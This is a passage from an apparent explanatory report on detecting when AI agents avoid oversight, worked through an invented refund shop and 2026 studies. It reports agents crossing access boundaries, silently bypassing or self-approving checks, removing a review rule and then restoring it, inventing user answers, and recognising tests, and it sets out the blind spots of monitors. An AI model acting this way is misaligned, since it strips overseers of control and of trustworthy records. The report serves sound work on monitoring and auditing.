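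Jensen-Shannon divergence is still defined when a category is missing from one side, and Ba recommends it where some categories are small. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes ProxyDrift, a monitoring system that uses a version of this measure because it reacts strongly when a heavily used category is missing from one side. But asking a person is not a heavily used category, so the divergence for a supplier agent that never asks would be 0.038, about 5% of the maximum.

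Combining many measures into one score makes a change in tool use even harder to detect. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures of behaviour, and tool frequency has a weight of about 8%. If that measure fell from perfect stability to zero while the rest stayed perfect, the index would drop from 1.00 to 0.92, still above the alarm level of 0.75. The index also counts less human intervention as greater stability. Rath tested it only in simulation.

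The invented shop should therefore chart calls to staff as a separate series. If the supplier agent's 1,000 questions were independent, chance would move the count by about 60 in either direction, so a drop to 300 would be obvious. The largest relative change in any category, a measure that Du Pisanie and colleagues describe, would be 70% here and would also reveal the drop. They warn that this measure readily flags small categories, so the shop should apply it only to a few oversight tools named in advance.

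Monitoring should track the number of times the agent uses oversight and escalation channels per 100 requests, because their share of all tool calls also changes with the number of calls per task. The count must also include questions the agent asks in an ordinary reply, since those may not involve a tool call.

### Agents that take more access than the task allows

Agents may also use data or tools that nobody authorised, so this is worth monitoring alongside oversight calls. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found such use in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and provides the contact record. One agent writes the email from that record, while another also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox to add detail. They use "drift" to mean that an agent oversteps its authority during a single run, not that it changes over months.

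Their Authorization Drift Benchmark covers four kinds of boundary:

- data, when the agent reads information beyond what the task allows
- tool, when it uses a tool outside its permitted set
- scope, when it does more than the user requested
- time, when it carries on after the task should have ended

Each of the 648 tasks can be completed within the boundaries, but remarks in the tools' results tempt the agent to cross them. These remarks, such as a mention of a related confidential document, make a further step look useful without instructing the agent to take it. Software counts a crossing when the agent makes a call listed as a violation, and a language model separately judges whether the agent completed the task.

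Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

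The six most capable models, which completed at least 90% of tasks, crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Most tasks could be completed without a crossing. When eight of the models attempted each task up to four times, at least one run did so on 86% of the tasks.

The benchmark is a stress test, so its rates do not show how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary work. The automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary. The rest went back for revision and, if that failed, to human review. One of the two models in those trials was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which then had the highest crossing rate in the main test. A person who audited 20 tasks found a workable way to comply in only 14. Many of the boundaries rest on unwritten professional norms, so users might have welcomed some of the extra steps.

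Weak models can score well by doing little. Llama 4 Maverick rarely crossed a boundary, but it also failed to complete almost three-quarters of the tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the same pattern when it was put in a framework that separates planning from execution. Its crossings fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but its success rate in runs without a crossing also fell, from 94% to 23%. An operator who sees fewer calls to sensitive data should therefore check whether the agent still finishes its work.

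Every model overstepped most often by reading too much data, and this tended to happen in the first half of a run. Widening the scope and working too long came later. A monitor that checks only the final action, such as a payment or an email, would miss the excess reading.

### Predicting a violation from the steps so far

Monthly shares show a change only after many runs. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to warn during a run. At each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules then assign the run one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run in which the agent reads sensitive records and saves a summary is rated mild. If the agent then sends something outside the organisation and cannot recall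 it, the rating becomes violated.

The monitor treats the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from earlier runs. An agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to elevated, and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. The monitor applies these chances repeatedly to calculate the probability of a violation within five steps, which is 46% for an agent at the mild level. It uses separate estimates for four categories of task. When the probability passes a set threshold, the software can block the action or ask a person to approve it.

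Claude Sonnet completed 357 runs on 40 simulated tasks, and 72 of these were kept for testing. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe runs. Because the test was small, the monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 83% to 99%, and its false-positive rate from 5% to 27%.

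Much of the monitor's success may come from distinguishing between categories of task. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every task in the first two categories before it started would catch 97% of violations and flag 12% of safe runs. The published results therefore do not show that the monitor can distinguish violations from safe runs within a category. The monitor also has no access to the content of what the agent sends, so it would still count an email as a leak if the agent had removed the sensitive details.

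Even if the rates held elsewhere, most alarms would be false where violations are rare. In the test, 36 of the 40 alarms were correct because more than half of the runs ended in a violation. The invented shop might instead apply the monitor to 10,000 runs, of which 1% go wrong.

| Invented shop, 10,000 runs | Runs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that go wrong | 100 | 94.7% | 95 |
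| Safe runs | 9,900 | 11.8% | 1,168 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,263 |

Only 95 of the 1,263 alarms, or about 7.5%, are true, so staff would have to read about 13 alarms to find one real violation. Because the test results are uncertain, the share of true alarms could be anywhere between about 3% and 17%. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be true.

The number of alarms would also be a poor way to track trends. If the share of bad runs doubled from 1% to 2%, the monthly total of alarms would rise by only about 7%. The alarms could still help the shop choose which runs staff should read, because a flagged run would be more than seven times as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

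### Harmless causes of a change

An operator can't tell from a change in tool shares alone what caused it. Du Pisanie and colleagues make the same point about stability measures in banking, where a shift may mean that the customers have changed or only that they are recorded differently. An operator needs to check several ordinary explanations before suspecting the agent.

| Cause | How it appears in the shares | How to check |
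|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A category appears and takes calls from older ones | Group tools by what they do, then recalculate both months |
| A renamed tool | One category drops to zero as another appears | Match tools by a fixed identifier instead of the name |
| A tool that behaves differently under the same name | Retries or follow-up calls increase | Log the tool's version, inputs and outputs, and repeat fixed test calls |
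| New work | Shares move along with the types of request | Compare shares within each type |
| Fewer calls per task | The share of one tool falls and the others rise | Use counts per request |

Renaming or replacing an escalation tool can make it look as if the agent has stopped escalating. If the invented shop replaces its "ask staff" tool with a ticket system, calls to the old tool drop to zero, even though staff receive the same cases as before. The quickest check is to count the cases that reach staff. New tools need a closer look because they may remove a chance to ask. For example, if the shop adds a tool that looks up an order and pays the refund in one call, the agent can no longer consult anyone between the two steps.

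A tool can change its behaviour while keeping its name, which is harder to notice. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of agent tools over 77 days and found seven whose behaviour had drifted. The difference in one AWS recommendation tool's answers grew gradually from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55. An alteration on the researchers' own computer made another tool appear to have changed when it had not, so this check can produce false positives.

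Detailed logs help to find such changes. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes software that recorded the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call, and a monitoring agent that reviewed the records in batches. The monitoring agent found that one data source had switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. If the invented refund agent relied on a fraud score from such a source, it would read a 75% risk as less than 1% and stop asking staff about suspicious requests. The shop would lose money until someone repaired the tool, even though the agent was not avoiding oversight.

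To account for new work, the operator can standardise tool shares by request type, as with the escalation rate. The date of a change can also help identify its cause, but a match with one known event does not rule out a second cause. A single software update can both rename a tool and replace the model, so after correcting for the new name, the shop should still count how many cases reach staff.

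## Actions that skip the oversight channel without a record

The number of cases that reach staff shows how often an agent uses a channel but leaves out the cases the agent settles alone. A silent bypass is an action that needed a check and took effect without one, leaving no entry in the channel's record. In the invented shop, the agent that skips the refund limit escalates 150 large refunds a month and pays another 250 without asking. The staff queue holds 150 requests, each decided by a named person, and would look the same if customers had asked for only 150 large refunds and the agent had escalated them all.

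Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a method that reads only an agent's records cannot distinguish between two histories that leave identical records. Suppose a person approved every action in one history, while in the other the agent took one further action without approval and did not log it. However carefully the method reads the records, it must give the same answer for both histories, so it will be wrong about one of them unless it answers "undecidable".

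### Kinds of bypass

An agent can get past a check in several ways, and each calls for a different search.

| Kind of bypass | Example from the invented shop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A required check omitted | The agent pays a $450 refund without asking staff | A payment with no matching approval |
| A weaker check substituted | The agent relies on an automatic fraud score where the rule requires a person | An approval from a source the rule does not accept |
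| The agent approves itself | The agent fills in the field reserved for a staff decision | An approval with no matching staff login |
| Work divided to stay below a limit | The agent pays the $450 in several smaller amounts | Payments for one order that add up to more than $200 |
| A route the check does not cover | The agent grants $450 of store credit with a tool that the shop left out of the approval process | Credit in the accounts that the refund records do not contain |

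An agent that approves its own action may leave an entry that looks like a staff decision. This is still a silent bypass, because the person required to decide made no entry. Divided payments are also hard to spot, because each one is within the limit. They can be legitimate too, since a customer may return two items from one order in different weeks.

Monitoring may miss a route because nobody considered it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026, test agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

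These categories describe what happened to the check and leave the cause open, so a silent bypass is not necessarily avoidance.

### Matching effects to approvals

To find actions that silently bypassed oversight, an operator needs a second record of what the agent did, written by something the agent does not control. For example, a bank records payments, a code repository records merged changes, and a mail server records delivered messages. The operator lists every recorded action that needed approval, looks for a valid approval for each, and investigates any action without one.

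Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends anything. An authorisation server, separate from the agent, records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries and a digital fingerprint of each attachment. For one email, the server logged an approval four seconds before delivery, with a matching recipient and fingerprint. For another, the gateway shows that a file went to a press address, and the agent's log shows that the user confirmed it in the chat window. The server has no approval for that email, so sending it violated the policy. The chat confirmation does not count as the required approval because the agent's own software wrote it.

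The invented shop can do the same with its refunds. A valid approval has to come from a staff login, name the order, cover the amount and precede the payment. The shop's payment provider supplies the record of effects. Suppose staff approve 140 of the agent's 150 requests and decline ten. Suppose they also refund 20 large orders themselves after phone calls, using the same payment account.

| Invented shop, orders refunded more than $200 in total | Orders |
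|---|---|
| In the payment provider's record | 410 |
| Matched to a valid approval | 140 |
| Unmatched | 270 |
| Unmatched, but paid by staff according to login records | 20 |
| Paid by the agent without approval | 250 |

The shop has to add up the payments for each order before it applies the limit. If the agent had paid 30 of the 250 refunds in parts of less than $200, a search for single large payments would find only the other 220.

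The unmatched payments need investigation because some have harmless explanations. In one of Zhao's examples, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person may have used the account to send the fourth, so Zhao leaves the verdict open until another record shows who sent it. The invented shop could avoid this problem by giving the agent its own payment login. Lost records can also create false suspicions. If the shop lost its approval log for one afternoon, every large refund from that afternoon would appear unapproved, and the shop should count those refunds as undecided.

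The operator should also check that each approval has a matching payment. A missing payment may mean that the payment failed or that the provider's export is incomplete. An incomplete export would also make the count of unapproved refunds too low.

One unapproved refund above $200 disproves the claim that staff approve every refund above that amount. To support the claim, the shop needs to find no such refund in the payment provider's records and know that every refund goes through that provider. If the agent can grant store credit, the shop also needs to check the store credit records against the approvals.

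Some bypasses leave no effect to match with a staff decision. If the shop also required a staff decision before the agent rejected a claim above $200, an agent that rejected one on its own would make no payment. To find these cases, the shop would have to start from customers' requests and look for claims above $200 that the agent closed without a staff decision.

Zhao's argument assumes that the independent records are accurate, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment. Its main requirement is modest. Before anyone looks at the results, the operator should write down the rule, the period, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each of them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the first of these duties will apply from December 2027. But as Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular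 claim.

### When the agent can write to a record

Reconciliation fails if the agent can write to either record. Suppose the invented refund agent can create entries in the approval record. If it adds one for each of its 250 refunds, the unmatched payments fall from 270 to the 20 that staff made, and the shop concludes that people approved all 250.

The same failure occurs if the agent can change the record of effects. Instead of the payment provider's record, the shop might use its own order system and rely on the agent to mark each refund as paid. If the agent leaves out the 250 unapproved refunds, the system shows 160 large refunds, all accounted for. The agent might omit them because of a software error or because it benefits from hiding them, and the record would look the same in either case.

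With most agent software, an auditor starts with only one record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. In its experiments, five harnesses ran 14 tasks, and AI models and a panel of people then answered questions about the runs using only the records. These readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record. The two readers that identified faults most often could not tell what a harness had left out of the record. A second record, which logged the traffic between the harness and the model, revealed both omissions and additions.

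Digital signatures do not reveal actions that the software never logged. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, but an action that was never logged leaves the chain intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao cites a test from *Hearsay* in which a chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 inserted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

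*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes having the service that receives an agent's request write the record. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log. For the invented shop, the bank would issue a receipt for every refund, whether or not the agent reported it. The method cannot cover services that do not issue receipts.

An operator can also restrict what the agent may change. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute: dividing duties between parties, and protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. In the shop, the agent could request approvals and payments, but only the staff system could write approvals and only the payment provider could record payments.

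### Checks that leave no outside record

Many required checks leave no trace in a bank's or a mail server's records. Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before sending money to a new bank account. The bank's record of the payment looks the same whether or not the agent confirmed it. To find out, someone has to read the transcript, the step-by-step record of the agent's run.

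A task's result is a poor guide to whether the agent skipped oversight. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state while breaking a mandatory rule. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check transcripts against them. They applied it to 424 simulated customer-service runs. In one, an airline's agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and received a perfect benchmark score because the database ended in the correct state. The tool flagged that the agent had not looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

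It is debatable whether the agent in the flagged case skipped a required check, because the confirmation step came from a plan that the tool's language model had predicted for the task. A detector needs to establish which checks apply before it can count bypasses.

### Transluce's study of coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, measures how often coding agents weaken checks on their own work in real sessions. It uses the term monitor evasion for cases in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. It looked for monitor evasion in 4,990 sessions from the public *SWE-chat* dataset, which comes from open-source developers, and 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The category is broader than silent bypass because it includes cases in which the agent told the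 user what it had done.

The language model Claude Opus 5 graded each session against a written rubric. Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a short description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised it by hand. They tested the rubric on 100 random sessions, read the cases Claude Opus 5 marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with their own labels for a small set. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, check the severe cases by writing the strongest argument that no evasion had taken place and then deciding whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again. Because GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the cases already marked severe, this check could correct false positives but could not find cases that Claude Opus 5 had missed.

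The judge first looks for a check in the session, such as an automatic test, a required reviewer or a written instruction. It then determines whether the check applies to the work, whether the agent did anything to weaken it, and whether the user authorised that. The judge disregards the agent's opinion that a check is irrelevant, and it still counts the evasion if the agent later restores the check.

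For authorisation, the test is whether the user knew what they were approving.

| What the user did | Does it authorise the bypass? |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to skip a specific check | Yes |
| Answered "yes" after the agent said a check was failing and proposed skipping it | Yes |
| Kept project instructions that clearly order a specific bypass | Yes, though Transluce calls this a grey zone |
| Said "just get it done", with no sign of knowing about the check | No |
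| Allowed the same bypass earlier, in a different context | No |

By this standard, a manager at the invented shop who tells the agent to clear the backlog has not waived the refund limit.

Transluce found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions. The evasion was severe in 1.9% (about 95 sessions), meaning that the agent's conduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Of Transluce's own sessions, 0.7% contained monitor evasion and 0.0% contained severe cases.

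In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that a reviewer must approve changes to the main version of the code, merged its own work, and immediately restored the rule. An operator who compared the settings before and after would have found no difference. Checking the log of settings changes, or checking merged code against the record of reviews, would have exposed the change.

Transluce attributes many of the severe cases to overeagerness. Agents described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they considered the change small. One noted that the user had explicitly asked for the full review process, then decided the fix was too minor to need it. Another turned off an automatic check for two folders to avoid fixing the errors it reported. Agents told to coordinate other agents often did the coding themselves, even after software had blocked them.

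These explanations fit the view that agents avoid the checks because they are rewarded for finishing tasks, but do not establish it, since an agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its choice. The study also gives only one rate for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the agents used the checks less over time.

A question log can be misleading, as in one case from the study's other category, overselling. An agent had to interview its user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned all sixteen questions marked as answered but with no content. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions. A monitor that counted questions would have recorded sixteen successful consultations, although the user had seen none of the questions. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

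The 1.9% rate is hard to generalize. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Removing those cases but keeping all the sessions in the total lowers the rate to about 1.1%. Many other sessions contained no check that an agent could evade. If half of the sessions had one, the severe rate among those would be 3.8%, which is more relevant to an operator with strict review rules.

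Omissions were harder to detect than actions because the judge had to search the whole transcript to show that an agent never started a required review. Transluce left out related behaviours such as laziness partly for this reason. Some users seemed content with the bypasses; one asked for more changes after the agent had repeatedly overridden the review requirement. Transcripts alone often do not show how much a skipped test mattered. The agent's own software wrote the transcripts, so the judge could not see any action missing from them.

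The study's data cannot be used to rank models either. Developers chose different models for different work, and about four-fifths of the sessions used Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5's 25% rate comes from nine of only 36 sessions. A fair comparison would require running every model on the same tasks.

### Estimating how many cases detectors missed

Two detectors that work separately can give an estimate of what both of them missed. In the invented shop, suppose that a language model reads transcripts and finds 40 omitted identity checks in a month. Staff who follow up customer complaints find 30, and 12 cases are on both lists. The model therefore found 12 of the 30 cases that staff found, or 40%. If it found the same share of all cases, its 40 finds imply a total of 100:

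estimated total = (found by the model × found by staff) ÷ found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 that nobody has seen.

Ecologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use with two inspectors who check the same items for defects. An operator has to record which cases each detector found alone and which both found. Staff should finish their own list before they see the model's, because otherwise they would confirm its finds and inflate the overlap.

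The estimate is rough because the two lists share only 12 cases, and chance alone gives a 95% range of about 75 to 145. False alarms raise the estimate, since a mistaken find by one detector rarely appears on the other's list. If ten of the model's 40 finds were mistaken and none of those ten were on the staff list, the corrected estimate would be 30 × 30 ÷ 12, or 75.

The method also assumes that the two detectors find cases independently. This fails when they tend to miss the same cases. Suppose the shop's agent skipped another 100 identity checks, but its transcripts wrongly show them as completed and the customers never noticed a problem. Neither the model nor the complaints team can find these cases.

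| Invented shop, omitted identity checks | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the detectors can find | 100 | 100 |
| Cases neither can find | 0 | 100 |
| Found by the model, by staff, by both | 40, 30, 12 | 40, 30, 12 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |
| True total | 100 | 200 |
| Unseen cases | 42 | 142 |

The shop would calculate the same total from the same lists, but that total would be half the true number. A weaker version of the problem arises when some cases are merely harder for both detectors to find. Both detectors then tend to find the same easy cases, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the detectors specialise in different cases, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

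*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures what a second reviewer adds by its chance of catching a fault that the first one missed:

1 − (chance that both miss ÷ chance that the first misses)

A second detector helps less the more it misses the same cases as the first. Without the shared blind spot, 60% of the invented cases get past the model and 42% get past both the model and staff, so staff catch 30% of what the model misses. With the blind spot, those figures rise to 80% and 71%, and staff catch only about 11% of what the model misses.

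Two detectors can give similar results because they apply the same rule. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested how agents responded to deliberately introduced faults. Between 10% and 85% of the responses it could classify were "quiet replacement", a type its detection rule could not represent. A second model running the same rule would still miss these responses.

Two detectors can also miss the same actions because they rely on the same source. Transluce's two models came from different companies, but both read the same transcripts, so neither could detect an action that the transcripts left out. A better second detector for the invented shop would use a different record, such as the identity service's log of the checks it ran. The two lists cannot show the size of any remaining blind spot, but some of it can be found with seeded cases, which are test cases with a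 known correct response placed among real work.

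## Tests that tell learning from avoidance

Suppose the invented shop finds that its mix of requests is the same as in the first month, but its escalation rate has fallen from 12% to 5%. In this version of the example, the shop sells cheaper goods, so only 100 of its 10,000 monthly requests exceed the refund limit. In the first month, 800 requests needed a person. The agent escalated 1,200 requests, including 720 of those 800.

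If the agent has learned, fewer of the same requests need a person. Suppose 450 a month still do, and the agent escalates 405 of them, or 90%. If the agent is avoiding oversight instead, 800 a month still need a person and it escalates 400, or 50%.

| Invented refund agent, cases per month | First month | Five months later, if it learned | Five months later, if it avoids oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
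| Escalations | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
| Requests that need a person | 800 | 450 | 800 |
| Of these, escalated | 720 | 405 | 400 |
| Of these, missed | 80 | 45 | 400 |
| Escalation precision | 60% | 81% | 80% |
| Escalation recall | 90% | 90% | 50% |

### Why reading the escalated cases is not enough

Precision rises from 60% to about 80% in both versions. A manager who read a sample of escalated cases would conclude that the agent had become better at choosing what to hand over, even if it now missed half of the cases that needed a person. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in research that uses a language model to label job postings as remote. The model is almost always right about the postings it labels remote, so a researcher who checked only those would not find the remote jobs it missed.

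The shop has to sample the 9,500 requests that the agent settled alone, because reading more of the escalated cases cannot show how many others the agent should have escalated. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected cases alone cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant cases the selection left out. They had legal searches and literature reviews in mind, but an agent that escalates also selects some cases for people to read and leaves out the rest.

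### Auditing the cases the agent settled alone

If staff read 200 of those requests at random, they should find about one missed escalation if the agent learned (200 × 45 ÷ 9,500 = 0.9) and about eight if it avoids oversight (200 × 400 ÷ 9,500 = 8.4). A sample of this size is usually enough to tell the two apart. Staff would find four or more misses in about 2% of such samples if the agent learned, and three or fewer in about 3% if it avoids oversight.

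The same sample gives only a rough estimate of recall. If staff have also read all 500 escalations, eight misses in the sample imply a recall between 35% and 71%, and one miss implies a recall between 61% and nearly 100%. So 200 cases are enough to tell these two agents apart, but not to confirm that either has a recall of 90%.

A sample with no misses gives an upper limit. If a share *q* of the unescalated cases were misses, a random sample of *n* cases would contain none with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The sample size at which that probability drops to 5% is

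*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *q*)

*SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored results in database queries, sizes its audits with the same formula. For a *q* of 1%, *n* is 299, so if staff read 299 cases and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that misses make up no more than about 1% of the pool.

One per cent of the pool is still 95 cases. That many misses would lower the recall of the agent that learned to 81%, and they could include 95 of the 100 refunds above the limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the total, recall could be as low as 50%. To rule out 45 or more misses, the shop would need to check about 630 cases and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit needs a sample that grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pool divided by the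 number of misses to rule out.

A good agent will often fail to produce a clean sample. The agent that learned still misses 45 cases, so about three out of four samples of 300 would contain at least one miss, and a single miss raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The guarantee holds only if the shop fixes the audit rule before it sees any results, so the shop can't keep drawing samples until it gets a clean one.

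### Sampling where misses are likely

A random audit mostly covers requests that were never in doubt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of which are defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The shop can instead sample more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose it divides the 9,500 requests into 9,000 routine ones and 500 risky ones, such as refunds just below the limit or requests with conflicting records. Suppose also that if the agent avoids oversight, 180 of its 400 misses are in the routine group and 220 are in the risky group. Staff read 100 requests from each group.

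| Invented shop | Requests settled alone | Misses in a sample of 100 | Estimated misses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Risky | 500 | 44 | 220 |
| Total | 9,500 | 46 | 400 |

The shop has to scale up each group separately. Pooling the samples would give 46 misses in 200, or 23%, and an estimate of 2,185 missed cases, more than five times the true number. Staff now have 46 misses to learn from instead of eight. But the estimated total is hardly more precise, with a margin of about 250 cases either way instead of 265. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 9,000 routine requests, so a shop that wants a precise total should read more of them.

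*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) automates this choice. Its method reserves a fixed share of the sampling for random draws and directs the rest to groups that are large and hard to predict. It then weights each finding by how unlikely the draw was. The random share is needed because the shop may be wrong about where the risk lies, and reweighting can't correct for a group that staff never sampled.

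The agent's own confidence scores can define the groups, even if they are unreliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that random sampling within each group makes the estimate valid, so poor scores only make the audit less efficient.

### Deciding which cases needed a person

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a missed escalation when they see one. They will sometimes disagree, and simple agreement is a misleading measure when most cases are harmless. In Jarmak's example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five, and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

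kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Two graders who passed everything would agree on every item and find nothing.

Small reviewing errors matter because misses are rare. If the invented shop's reviewers wrongly mark 2% of harmless requests as missed escalations, the sample from the agent that learned will show about five misses instead of one, and its recall will appear to be 63%.

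The shop can reduce this problem by mixing unescalated cases from the first month with recent ones and having the same people read both without knowing the dates. With the same 2% error, they would find about six misses per 200 in the first month, then about five later if the agent learned or 12 if it avoids oversight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this argument about AI judges, whose biases cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after. Reviewers should not see the agent's explanation either, since a confident one could sway them. In the audit for *Governance by Evidence* (2025), the person who reviewed 1,000 publications saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons.

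Past approvals are a poor substitute for this work because they exist only for cases the agent escalated. They also don't reliably show whether a case needed escalation, since staff may approve without looking closely, and a refund above the limit needs a person even if staff always approve it.

Pan suggests a better rule in a practitioner's blog post, *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*. An escalation was necessary if the person took an action the agent was not permitted to take, or used information the agent did not have. The shop can also apply this rule to cases the agent handled itself. A refund that turned out to be right was still a missed escalation if the agent had guessed the purchase date. The rule doesn't cover cases where the agent has all the facts but they conflict, so the shop would have to add those.

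### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known answer, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the agent should have escalated it to a person. The shop might write a request for $450, or one that depends on a date that isn't in any record, and send it from a test account among real requests.

Twenty such cases can separate a recall of 90% from one of 50%. The agent that learned should escalate about 18 of them, and the agent that avoids oversight about 10. If the shop counts 15 or more escalations as learning, it will misjudge either agent in no more than about 2% of tests. A random audit needs 200 cases to separate the agents as well, because most of those cases never needed a person. Rewording the 20 cases does not create more evidence. Kaplan's test of whether models accept being stopped or modified uses six wordings of each of 30 questions, but he counts only 30 independent questions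 because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree.

The shop should also plant requests that the agent ought to be settling alone by now, such as a smudged receipt with a valid order number. An agent that has learned will look up the order and decide correctly. Without these cases, an agent that escalated every odd-looking request would get a perfect score.

Seeded cases reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that placed vulnerable services, which the agent had no permission to attack, beside unusually hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted services in 55.4% of runs, and its successor Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just refused an action. Yet when OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' past coding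 tasks, a monitor flagged serious overreach in 34. In one, Astra set up a recurring helper agent, gave it more access than the job needed and turned off its per-action approval without asking. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that can tell seeded cases from real ones might escalate only the seeded ones, and the test would then overstate the agent's recall. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and formal tests make this easy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were mostly in the format,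 such as exam-style questions.

An operator cannot rely on the agent to mention its suspicion that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An operator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

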